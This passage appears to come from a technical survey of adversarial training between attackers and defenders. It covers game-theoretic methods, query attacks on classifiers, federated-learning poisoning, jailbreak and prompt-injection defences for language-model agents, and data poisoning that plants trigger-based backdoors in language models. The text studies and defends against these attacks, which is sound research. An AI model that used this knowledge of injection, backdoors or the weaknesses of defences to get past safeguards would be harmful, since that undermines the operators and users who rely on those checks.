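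A defender trained only on attack 1 learns to use filter 1. It does well in a test on attack 1, which succeeds only 10% of the time, but an attacker who switches to attack 2 succeeds 70% of the time. Training on equal shares of both attacks doesn't solve this, because each filter then lets through 40% of attacks. The defender therefore has no reason to prefer the 40–60 mixture of filters and may settle on filter 1 alone.

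### Three ways to train both sides

**Independent learning.** Each side runs a single-player algorithm and takes no account of the other's learning.

1. Both sides start with arbitrary policies.
2. They play a batch of games against each other.
3. Each side adjusts its policy slightly in the direction that would have earned it more in that batch.
4. They return to step 2 with the new policies.

In the example, let $p$ be the probability of attack 1 and $q$ the probability of filter 1. The attacker's success rate is $0.2+0.4p+0.5q-pq$. With steps of size $\eta$, the attacker changes $p$ by $\eta(0.4-q)$ and the operator changes $q$ by $\eta(p-0.5)$. The two policies spiral away from the equilibrium, because each simultaneous step multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 steps, unless $p$ or $q$ reaches 0 or 1 first. Sahitaj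 and colleagues saw similar failures in signalling games whose only equilibrium was mixed.

In chess or Go, a program can train by self-play, against copies of itself. A filter and a fraudster have different actions, so each trains against the latest version of the other.

1. Freeze the attacker and train the defender until it stops improving.
2. Freeze the new defender and train the attacker in the same way.
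3. Repeat.

The environment now stays fixed during each training phase, but the phases are alternating best responses, so in the example they produce the endless cycle. A common remedy is to save every version and train against opponents drawn at random from the collection. This is close to fictitious play, and the theorem that Xu and colleagues used for honeypots covers the example. The share of saved defenders that use filter 1 approaches 40%, although the latest defender keeps switching. The operator should therefore deploy a defender drawn at random from the collection rather than the latest one.

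The **double oracle** method also keeps old policies, but it calculates how often to use each. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) describes the method for zero-sum games.

1. Start with one or a few policies for each side.
2. Play every saved attacker against every saved defender and record the average results in a payoff table.
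3. Solve the table for its equilibrium, which gives each side a mixture of its saved policies.
4. Find each side's best response to the other's mixture, searching all possible policies.
5. Add these responses to the table and return to step 2. Stop when neither response improves on the current equilibrium.

The method starts with attack 1 and filter 1, so the first table has one cell, with an attack success rate of 10%. The attacker's best response to filter 1 is attack 2, while filter 1 is already the operator's best response to attack 1. In the second table, the attacker uses attack 2 and succeeds 70% of the time, so the operator adds filter 2. The third table is the full game. In its solution, the operator uses filter 1 with probability 40%. No new policy beats this solution, so the method stops.

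A realistic filter has too many possible policies to search them all in step 4. A version of double oracle called policy space response oracles (PSRO) instead trains a neural network by reinforcement learning. The opponent's mixture stays fixed during training, so the learner's environment doesn't change. Double oracle is guaranteed to converge to an equilibrium if the best responses are exact, but PSRO loses this guarantee because reinforcement learning only approximates them. If the attacker's training misses a weakness in the defence, PSRO can stop too early. Training new attackers against the final defence checks for this.

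Filling in the table also takes a lot of computation as the number of policies grows, since 20 policies on each side require 400 match-ups. The website's game isn't zero-sum, so step 3 would need a general equilibrium solver and a rule for choosing between equilibria if there are several.

### Retraining in turns on image classifiers

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues trained attacks on image classifiers that return a class but no score. The attacker wants the classifier to assign an image to a particular wrong class. The attack starts from an image of that class and moves it towards the original, using the classifier's answers to make sure it keeps the wrong label. The attack counts as successful if the image gets within a distance of 3 of the original in at most 5,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average starting distance was 20.

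The defence changes the system's responses without changing the classifier. It stores suspicious queries, and if a new query closely resembles the latest of them, it returns the second most likely class instead of the most likely one. Reinforcement learning adjusts how similar a query must be to count as suspicious. For the attacker, it adjusts three or four settings of an existing attack and, in later rounds, image transformations that hide the similarity. On the website, a similar defence would tell a suspected fraudster that a submission had appeared while showing it to nobody else. This would work until the fraudster checked from another account.

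The tests used two attacks. HSJA estimates the direction of the boundary between two classes, and BAGS is a guided random search. Half the queries in each test came from simulated honest users.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | HSJA succeeds | BAGS succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, no active defence | 100% | 5% |
| Standard attack, defence with hand-chosen settings | 7% | 0% |
| Attack learns against that defence | 85% | 93% |
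| Defence learns against the standard attack | 0% | 0% |
| Attack learns against the trained defence | 2% | 30% |
| Defence learns against that attack | 0% | 0% |
| Both learn at once, best case for the attack | 23% | 5% |
| Both learn at once, best case for the defence | 1% | 0% |

The hand-chosen defence looked strong against an attack that didn't learn, but weaker once the attack could learn. With adversarial training alone, HSJA still succeeded every time, and accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.7% to 87.8%. The active defences lowered that accuracy by at most about 0.3 percentage points.

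Training the defence against a fixed attack gave mixed results. On the photographs, the trained defence was much harder for a learning attack to beat than the hand-chosen one. On handwritten digits, the same was true against HSJA, but BAGS succeeded 39% of the time after learning against the trained defence, compared with 29% after learning against the hand-chosen one. This gap is consistent with overfitting to the fixed attack, but with 100 test cases it could also be chance.

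The experiments don't isolate the gain from joint training. The two table rows in which both sides learn at once show how those two learners did against each other, and the published tables include no new attack trained against the resulting defence. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues did test the defence, after two rounds of training, against OARS, an adaptive attack by another team. The OARS version of HSJA succeeded 50% of the time, as often as it did against an existing defence that never learns, so most of what the trained defence had learned about HSJA evidently applied to one way of running that attack. After retraining against OARS, the defence let through 5%.

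### False traffic data and a trained detector

Eghtesad and colleagues applied PSRO to navigation apps that rely on data from their users. The attacker submits false travel times to steer drivers onto worse routes and increase total travel time. The detector sees the last five steps of reported travel times and decides at each step whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm stops the attack, while a false alarm brings the detector a fixed penalty. PSRO started from two policies, never attacking and never raising an alarm, and converged within a few rounds.

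Eghtesad and colleagues tested the trained detector on two artificial road networks and a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. It did 4%, 34% and 14% better, respectively, than the best alternative, a statistical detector that learns what normal traffic looks like and flags unlikely readings. It also remained effective against two simpler attacks that weren't used in training. The gain over the statistical detector could come from training on any attacks at all, rather than from training against an attacker that learns, because they didn't train a detector on fixed attacks for comparison. Their significance tests compare 64 simulated episodes with the same trained policies, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

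Another problem is that the false-alarm penalty in the traffic game depends on the attacker as well as the detector. Under the reward formula used by Eghtesad and colleagues, an alarm is false if no attack is under way at that step, so an attacker who pauses can turn a correct alarm into a false one, which the attacker in the website's payoff table couldn't do. Eghtesad and colleagues treat the game as equivalent to a zero-sum game because they take the penalty to depend only on the detector. Since it doesn't, the mixture that solves the zero-sum table may not be an exact equilibrium of the traffic game.

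### Preparing for unknown poisoning attacks

A defender against poisoning may not know which attack to train for. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a server. Malicious devices send updates that ruin the model or plant a backdoor.

In Li and colleagues' game, the state is the shared model. The attacker chooses the malicious updates, and the server chooses how to combine all the updates and how to clean the resulting model. Li and colleagues reduce the server's choice to three numbers because a larger set of actions would take too long to search. The attacker's hidden type includes its goal, its method and the settings of that method.

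The server leads, as in a Stackelberg game, but it doesn't commit to a fixed policy. It commits to a starting policy and a way of adapting it. Training looks for the starting policy $\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[J_D\big(\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau),\;\phi^*_\xi,\;\xi\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is the attacker's type, $\tau$ is a record of play against it, and $J_D$ is the server's expected total reward. The term $\theta+\eta\hat\nabla J_D(\tau)$ is the server's policy after one step of learning from that record, and $\phi^*_\xi$ is the attacker's best response to the adapted policy. A good starting policy may be mediocre against every attack as long as it improves quickly against whichever one the server faces.

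The training takes place in a simulation and has one loop inside another.

1. Draw several types of attacker.
2. For each type, adapt the server's starting policy by one step.
3. Freeze the adapted policy and train that attacker against it.
4. Work out which change to the starting policy would have helped most against the trained attackers, averaged over the types, and make a small change in that direction.
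5. Repeat.

The server's policy is frozen while the attackers learn, so their environment doesn't change. Li and colleagues prove that the method approaches a point where neither side can gain much from a small change to its policy. Halving the tolerated error takes about four times as many rounds with 16 times as many samples in each, or 64 times the data overall. The proof requires the two sides' interests to be strictly opposed. Attacks meant to ruin the model meet this condition, but a backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the proof doesn't clearly cover backdoors.

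The tests used 100 simulated devices, usually with 5 or 10 of them malicious. One version of the defence was trained on a set of fixed attacks and did well when it faced them again. When an attack on accuracy was combined with a backdoor spread over several devices, this version kept accuracy at 69.3%, and the backdoor worked 21.4% of the time. With an established defence, accuracy was slightly higher, at 70.1%, but the backdoor worked 76.2% of the time.

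A second version trained against attackers that learn, so comparing it with the version trained on fixed attacks directly tests the effect of training against a learning opponent. When both faced a learning attacker, the second version adapted quickly, while the version trained on fixed attacks adapted slowly on handwritten digits and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10. This test favours the second version because it had trained against that kind of opponent. In a fairer test, using a fixed attack it had never seen, the second version did only slightly worse than a third version that had also trained on that attack. Li and colleagues show these results as curves and give no summary figure for the gain.

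Both versions depend on the simulation resembling the real attack. When the server didn't know the pattern that triggers a backdoor, the backdoor still worked nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Reconstructing the pattern from the devices' updates reduced that rate considerably. The server also needed 100 or 200 genuine examples of its own to build the simulation. The website would have these in the examples its moderators had labelled.

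In other work on federated learning, *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (2025) trains only the server, which has to infer from noisy evidence over many rounds how far to trust each device. This avoids the shifting environment, but it doesn't prepare the server for attackers who learn in response. In *StratFL*, Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026) model an attacker who poisons only occasionally, in a repeated game where neither side sees the other's actions and both update their beliefs. They report 10% higher accuracy than existing methods.

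### Defending language-model agents

In *AdvEvo-MARL*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also trained attackers and defenders together, for AI agents built on language models. Teams of three agents had to solve problems while resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model past its safety rules. The attackers first learned from about 4,000 examples, then kept revising their prompts as the defenders improved. The defenders earned rewards for safe responses and for correct answers, with safety weighted twice as heavily as correctness in the first half of training and half as heavily in the second.

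The defenders became safer. In one test, the attacker altered the user's instructions to a fully connected team, in which every agent could write to every other. The larger untrained model produced harmful output in 28–35% of cases, depending on the task, and the trained one in 7–15%.

Pan and colleagues also compared joint training with training defenders on a fixed pool of attack prompts. Joint training lowered attack success by 12% in a test where one team member had a malicious profile, but the difference was marginal for the other two kinds of attack. It also improved scores on ordinary tasks by up to 4%. All these tests used prepared attacks, so they don't show how well the defenders would resist an attacker trained against the finished team.

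A team's final answer can also be safe even when some of its agents respond unsafely. In one fully connected team of the smaller trained models, only 6.7% of final outputs were harmful, but about half the agents gave an unsafe response at some point. An untrained team with a separate guard agent had a lower rate of harmful outputs in the same test, at 3.3%.

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of each stage of training more clearly. Its agents use tools for tasks such as shopping, banking and travel booking. The attacker can hide instructions in what the tools return, watch what the agent does, and revise its next attempt within the same task. Attacker and defender both train by reinforcement learning against the current opponent and saved earlier ones. The defender then learns from 5,760 demonstrations of stronger models completing tasks safely, mostly while under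 attack by the saved attackers.

| Defender | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Trained on fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Trained jointly, current opponents only | 28.1% | 52.9% |
| Trained jointly, current and past opponents | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| The same, then trained on demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% |

Joint training lowered attack success by only about 3 percentage points compared with training on fixed attacks, and keeping past opponents in training lowered it by another 2. The share of tasks completed safely rose more, by about 8 points in total. These figures come from one trained model for each training setup, tested three times, so the small differences could partly reflect luck in training.

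Almost all the remaining improvement came with the demonstrations, but joint training also contributed to that improvement. Zhang and colleagues varied the starting point and the source of the attacks while keeping the teachers and the amount of data the same. The table shows how often adaptive attacks succeeded in each case.

| Defender before the demonstrations | Demonstrations under fixed attacks | Demonstrations under jointly trained attackers |
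|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Jointly trained | 9.0% | 0.25% |

Demonstrations alone reduced attack success from about 41% to 15%, and joint training accounts for nearly all the rest of the drop. Joint training improved the defender's starting point and produced attackers that drew more useful demonstrations from the teachers. One of the two teachers already resisted all but 0.4% of the adaptive attacks, so an operator who has no safer model to learn from couldn't count on either benefit being this large.

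Anyone reusing this design should first check its rewards. The defender gets 1 for completing a task safely, −0.2 for failing without being compromised, and −1 if the attack succeeds. Suppose that an agent either attempts a task or refuses it, and that every attempt the attacker doesn't compromise succeeds. If the chance of compromise is $x$, an attempt has an expected reward of $1-2x$, which is better than the −0.2 for refusing whenever $x$ is below 60%. That much risk may be tolerable for an agent that looks up train times, but an agent that can move money needs a much larger penalty for compromise, just as the website's operator needs its own figure for a missed fraud.

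Zhang and colleagues also froze the finished defender and kept training an attacker against it. That attacker succeeded in at most 0.59% of the runs in which it had a chance to act. But when four saved attackers each made two attempts at every case, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. All these attackers were built on the same base model as the defender, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses these missed.

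## Testing a trained defence against new attackers

Training usually stops when both sides' average rewards level off. This shows only that the two learners have stopped finding improvements against each other. They may not have reached an equilibrium, where no improvements remain, because the reward curve would look the same either way.

Cycling can also produce a flat curve. In the earlier game with two attacks and two filters, the endless cycle of best responses had an average success rate of 40%, the same as the equilibrium. A curve smoothed over whole cycles would look settled, even though the operator's current filter would always be vulnerable to one of the attacks. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) notes that policy-gradient learners, which improve in small steps, generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in plain self-play.

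*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026), however, looked for training runs that had settled but could still be exploited, and found none in a simplified poker game and six small matrix games. But these games are small enough that every plan can be listed, and the test measured average play over time. Neural networks trained on larger games have given worse results.

### Exploitability

The exploitability of a defence $\pi_D$ is the amount that the best possible attacker gains over the value of the game:

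$$\mathrm{Expl}(\pi_D)=\max_{\pi_A}\,u_A(\pi_A,\pi_D)-v.$$

Here $u_A$ is the attacker's expected payoff, and $v$ is that payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. In the two-filter game, always using filter 1 has an exploitability of 70% − 40% = 30 points, while the 40–60 mixture has none. Definitions vary, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning*, for example, defines exploitability as half the sum of both players' gains.

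An exact calculation has to search the whole game, so for large games Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, proposed training an attacker against the fixed policy and measuring its gain. In small games their estimate converged to the exact figure, and in large ones the trained attacker learned to exploit even a strong AlphaZero agent. A trained attacker may miss the best attack, so its gain is only a lower bound, and a low figure can mean either a strong defence or a weak attacker. The value $v$ is also usually unknown, so many papers report the attacker's success rate instead.

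The definition also assumes a zero-sum game. In the website's payoff table, when accounts cost €3, the attacker's best response earns less against the strict filter, but the operator loses less with the lenient one. When payoffs aren't zero-sum, the tester should report the operator's loss under the attacker's best response.

### A third attack

Suppose there is a third attack that training never discovered. It succeeds 50% of the time against either filter.

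| Attack success | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | 40–60 mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 10% | 60% | 40% |
| Attack 2 | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Attack 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Training on the first two attacks gives the 40–60 mixture and a reported value of 40%. An attacker who finds attack 3 succeeds 50% of the time, and no other mix of the two filters lowers that rate. The operator can hold every attack to at most 50% by using filter 1 between 20% and 60% of the time, so the true value of the game is 50%.

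The 40–60 mixture lies in that range, so it is still an optimal strategy, with zero exploitability in the larger game. The 40% guarantee was wrong because a trained equilibrium holds only for the strategies included in training. Retraining on the same two filters can't recover the missing ten points.

The operator needs a new filter. If filter 3 lets through 50% of attacks 1 and 2 but only 20% of attack 3, the operator can use it a quarter of the time and split the rest 40–60 as before. Each attack then succeeds 42.5% of the time, which is the value of the new game. Double oracle would produce the same improvement only if it found both attack 3 and filter 3 during training.

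### Running the test

A practical test has four steps.

1. Freeze the defence. If it keeps learning in service, freeze its learning rule and let it adapt as it would in use.
2. Train new attackers against it. Use several starting points, more than one method, and larger budgets than the attackers had during the defence's own training.
3. Record success at several budgets, and continue until it stops rising.
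4. Retest the strongest attacker on new cases. Report its success with the false-alarm rate at the same settings and the spread over random seeds, for both attackers and defences.

Research on games offers several ways to test a trained policy against new attackers. *NashPG* (2025) calculates exploitability exactly in two small poker games and, in larger ones, trains a newly initialised attacker for 10,000 updates against each saved policy. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate attacker for each seat at the table in Liar's Poker, because a policy may be weak in only one position. The policy became harder for these attackers to exploit as its training went on.

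In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker trained to convergence beat the policies from every method tested in a two-player game, including PSRO, so none of the methods had reached an equilibrium. Two-player training still helped, since a policy trained as a single player was easier to exploit than almost all the others.

Direct matches between two defences can't replace this test. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks*, studied the champion program of a card-game competition and a rival that plans each turn by search. One version of the rival won 50.5% of its games against the champion, so the two looked equal. A trained attacker then won about 90% of games against the champion but 62% against a version of the rival. Before attacking the rival, Rubin reproduced a published attack on the champion, with a success rate of 90.1% compared with 90.4% originally.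 This control shows that the attack method can find a weakness where one exists. Rubin ran only one attack per defence, however, so differences smaller than this 28-point gap could be chance.

The strongest attacker's success rate is the one to report, because the average over attackers can be misleading. If four of five training runs produce attackers that succeed 40% of the time, and the attacker in the fifth discovers attack 3, the average is 42%, but anyone who knows about attack 3 succeeds 50% of the time.

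Picking the strongest result also tends to overstate that attacker's success rate. Suppose ten attackers all have a true success rate of 40%, and the tester tries each on a separate set of 100 cases. The best will score about 47% or 48% on average, by luck alone. Retesting the best attacker on new cases removes this bias.

The false-alarm rate matters because a filter that blocks everything stops every attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's policy. The tester measures how much useful work the defended system does compared with an undefended one, and how often it interrupts a person for approval. For the website, the equivalent measures are how many honest submissions the filter blocks and how many submissions it sends to moderators.

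### Nine rounds of training in Go

Researchers found that a weak attacker, which loses to amateurs, beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The attacker lured KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group, a trick that people easily learn to avoid. Go should still be a favourable case for adversarial training, because the rules are fixed, the game is zero-sum, and programs play far better than people.

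In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this "cyclic" attack. For the first, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the attack to the program's training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a program on a different kind of neural network, to see whether the usual design caused the weakness.

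A Go program's strength depends partly on its visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions | Trained from an early version of the original attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
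| Nine rounds of training | Trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | Adapted from the original attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defender beat all eight attackers it had trained against. The separate attacker had no access to the intermediate defenders and used less than 5% as much compute as the defender, but still won 81% of games at 512 visits. It had found another variation of the cyclic attack. The defender had learned to stop particular versions of the attack but not the attack in general. *SoK*, an earlier survey (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), had described the same narrow protection in other uses of deep reinforcement learning.

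The table also shows why testing against one new attacker isn't enough. The separate attacker almost always lost at 4,096 visits, so a tester who used only that attacker might have concluded that extra search solved the problem. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

Weak attackers also distorted the training record. In three of the rounds, the defender appeared much more robust because its attacker did poorly. The final attacker later beat those defenders, so Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck. Finding attacks used 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, and researchers who cut the attacker's computation can easily mistake a failed search for a successful defence.

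The training made attacks require more resources, particularly against a defender that searches more. In a game whose payoffs account for those resources, this could deter an attacker even though the defence isn't secure. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and defences that update during use as possible improvements, but didn't test them.

Go programs remain far stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a three-game match against KataGo (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수*, 2026), but he had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). A month later the champion Ke Jie said that people could beat the best programs by deliberately playing confused-looking moves, a method first found by weak programs (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remark is anecdotal, but it fits the finding by Tseng and colleagues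 that a human expert could reproduce several of their attacks.

### Adaptive attacks on other defences

Defences for language models have failed in much the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most of them. The attacks came from automated searches, reinforcement learning and more than 500 people in a competition. The human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise warns that tests with non-adaptive attacks can overstate security.

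Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that took. Someone building a game in which effort reduces the attacker's payoff needs to know both.

Later studies use smaller budgets. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tests a guard for AI agents by rerunning the original attack process against the finished guard, with the same three rounds of refinement. The success rate of adaptive attacks fell in all six risk categories, from 43.3% to 8.3% in one but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in another. An attacker free to choose would pick the second of these, so an average over all six would hide the main weakness. Keeping the budget equal makes the comparison fair, but doesn't show what a more persistent attacker could do.

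*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes adaptive testing of web-browsing agents as still limited in scope. The attackers in its tests know how a defence works and can query it for up to ten rounds, but they can't apply what they learn on one web page to the next. Real attackers can, so tests under this restriction may understate the risk.

However thorough the search, only a worst-case guarantee such as randomized smoothing can rule out an undiscovered attack.

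### Attacks on the training process

The tests so far assume that the simulated game matches the real one. An attacker who can alter the training data may be able to make a bad defence pass all of these tests.

*Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) studies learners who work out an equilibrium from recorded play. It shows that, under mild conditions, an attacker who changes the recorded rewards can make any chosen pair of non-random strategies look like the only equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game.

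The two-filter game shows how this works. Suppose the operator has logged 100 trials of each attack against each filter and estimates the success rates from them. The attacker wants the operator to use filter 1 all the time. For attack 1 against filter 1 to look like the only equilibrium, two things must appear true:

- Against attack 1, filter 1 does better than filter 2. This is already the case, at 10% compared with 60%.
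- Against filter 1, attack 1 does better than attack 2. The real figures are 10% and 70%, so the log must show attack 2 succeeding in at most 9 of its 100 trials instead of 70.

Changing 61 recorded outcomes is therefore enough to make the operator conclude that filter 1 limits attacks to a 10% success rate, when attack 2 really succeeds 70% of the time. A new attacker trained in a simulator built from this log wouldn't find the problem, because attack 2 looks useless there too and the false equilibrium has zero exploitability in that simulator.

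Wu and colleagues compute the smallest changes with a linear program. Some learners allow for a range of games consistent with the data, and an attacker targeting them has to make the false equilibrium hold in all of those games. The website's operator could also check the simulator against a separate set of test frauds with known outcomes.

An attacker can also keep tampering while the players learn. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, ICLR 2025) considers an attacker who changes the payoffs that one player observes. That player settles on a different strategy and the others adjust to it, so the group converges to the wrong point. The false payoffs match the true ones at the victim's new strategy, so the attacker has to change them less and less as learning settles down.

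This means an attacker can poison fast learners with a smaller total change to the payoffs. If the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $t^{-2\alpha}$ after $t$ rounds, Yao and colleagues' attack needs a total change of at most about $T^{1-2\alpha/3}$ over $T$ rounds. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, this bound is 100,000 for the fastest learner they consider ($\alpha$ = 0.25) and about 630,000 for a slow one ($\alpha$ = 0.05).

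Shrinking the learning steps more quickly protects against tampering, but it makes the guaranteed rate of learning much slower. Without tampering, the fastest method needs four times as many rounds to halve its squared error. If the operator tunes it to withstand total tampering of order $T^{0.9}$, guaranteeing the same halving requires multiplying the number of rounds by about 33,000.

Yao and colleagues confirmed the pattern in 20 simulated runs of a market game in which 10 to 100 firms choose how much to produce. Poisoning one firm changed the outcome, but by less when there were more firms, and faster learning required less tampering. The theorem covers games in which each player's payoff curves downwards around a single best choice. It also requires the attacker to know the victim's payoff function. The two-filter game doesn't have this form, so the result suggests that filter training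 may be vulnerable but doesn't show that it is.

Joint training can also magnify other kinds of interference. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a player's options during training. The player averaged −0.975 against an opponent that was also learning, compared with −0.841 against a fixed one. Training the player with random sets of options missing didn't protect it.

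Some learning problems resist poisoning without any special defence. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, consider a single learner whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. This could describe a defender training against a frozen attacker. They call poisoning cheap if the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. It is possible if and only if some false reward function does all of the following:

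- It leaves the rewards for the attacker's preferred policy unchanged.
- It makes that policy strictly better than every alternative in each situation the policy reaches.
- It stays within the size limits and linear form that the learner assumes.

For example, suppose an operator chooses between a low, a middle and a high threshold, and assumes that the reward changes along a straight line from low to high. The middle threshold's estimated reward is then always the average of the other two, so false rewards can't make it look strictly best, and an attacker can't steer the operator to it with little tampering. But the operator also couldn't discover that the middle threshold was best if it really were, so the protection depends on a straight-line assumption that may be wrong.

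Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the condition on learned linear versions of three simulated control tasks. Attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the cases where the condition predicted success and failed in 88–95% of the cases where it predicted failure. The same task could be vulnerable in one version and resistant in another, so resistance in one version doesn't guarantee that the original task is safe.

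### A checklist for judging a claim

1. **Were any attackers trained after the defence was frozen?** If not, the claim covers only the attackers used in training.
2. **Could those attackers have found a weakness?** Look for more than one method, success rates that have stopped rising with budget, and a control in which the same attackers break a defence known to be weak.
3. **Is the headline figure the strongest attack?** An average over attackers or categories isn't enough, and the winner needs a retest on new cases.
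4. **What did the defence do to honest users?** The false-alarm rate must come from the same settings as the attack results.
5. **Is the improvement larger than the spread between training runs?** Many test cases on one trained model don't answer this.
6. **Which strategies does the "equilibrium" include?** Treat its value as provisional if an obvious attack or filter is missing.
7. **Whose payoff does the paper report?** If the game isn't zero-sum, look for the operator's loss as well as the attacker's gain.
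8. **Who could have changed the data or rewards behind the simulation?** If an attacker could, the paper needs a check against outcomes that the attacker couldn't touch.

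## Comparing the models with real poisoning and evasion

A defence can pass every test in that checklist and still fail in service, because the tests rely on the modeller's assumptions about the game. In most of the games so far, the operator knows who the players are and what each one wants, sees every round and soon learns its outcome. The attacker picks its best move from a list the modeller has written down. Each of these assumptions fails in at least one documented attack. A modeller can correct some of them with better data, but other failures leave the operator with almost nothing to learn from.

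### Demonstrations and campaigns

Most published attacks are laboratory demonstrations by researchers of what an attacker could do. Filling in a payoff table requires evidence of what real attackers chose to do, what resources they used and what they gained, which only observed campaigns provide.

Catalogues of real-world attacks sometimes mix research demonstrations with malicious attacks. Raff and colleagues reviewed published cases and found that academics had carried out some of them. These attacks sometimes targeted production systems but were not malicious, so it is unclear who would mount the same attacks for gain. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compare the six most studied attacks with how organisations use AI. They note that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one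 part of a larger pipeline.

The record of campaigns has the opposite bias. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems, points out that the most successful operations never become public, since victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to publicize them. A lack of reported poisoning is therefore weak evidence that poisoning is rare.

One well-known case did happen in public. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recount how Microsoft released a chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations. Users sent it abusive messages, and within 24 hours it was posting harmful tweets. The feedback was fast and visible, as a repeated game requires. But the attacker was a crowd with no single payoff, and there was no individual for Microsoft to deter.

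### Counting poisoned documents

Models of poisoning usually give the attacker a share of the training data, such as the 20% in Ou and Samavi's tests. A share seems to be the wrong unit for backdoors in language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to test this for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and larger models received proportionally more text. Souly and colleagues mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and trained each combination three times. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor.

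The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If the attack had required the same share of the training text at every size, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of poisoned examples still determined how well the attack worked, even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

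Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours, partly because they could measure these before a model had learned to follow instructions. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. The experiments also don't show how many poisoned documents, between 100 and 250, the attack needs to start working.

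In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoning survives later training on clean data and whether it can cause a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent produced the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts. The smallest agent did so for 13.1%.

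That 0.1% amounts to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested a rarer trigger, which had a success rate of 10.5% at the full dose and 1.4% with 2,500 documents. A run with 50,000 documents reached 0.8%, so these low figures are noisy. The earlier study's figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and a modeller shouldn't use it for every backdoor.

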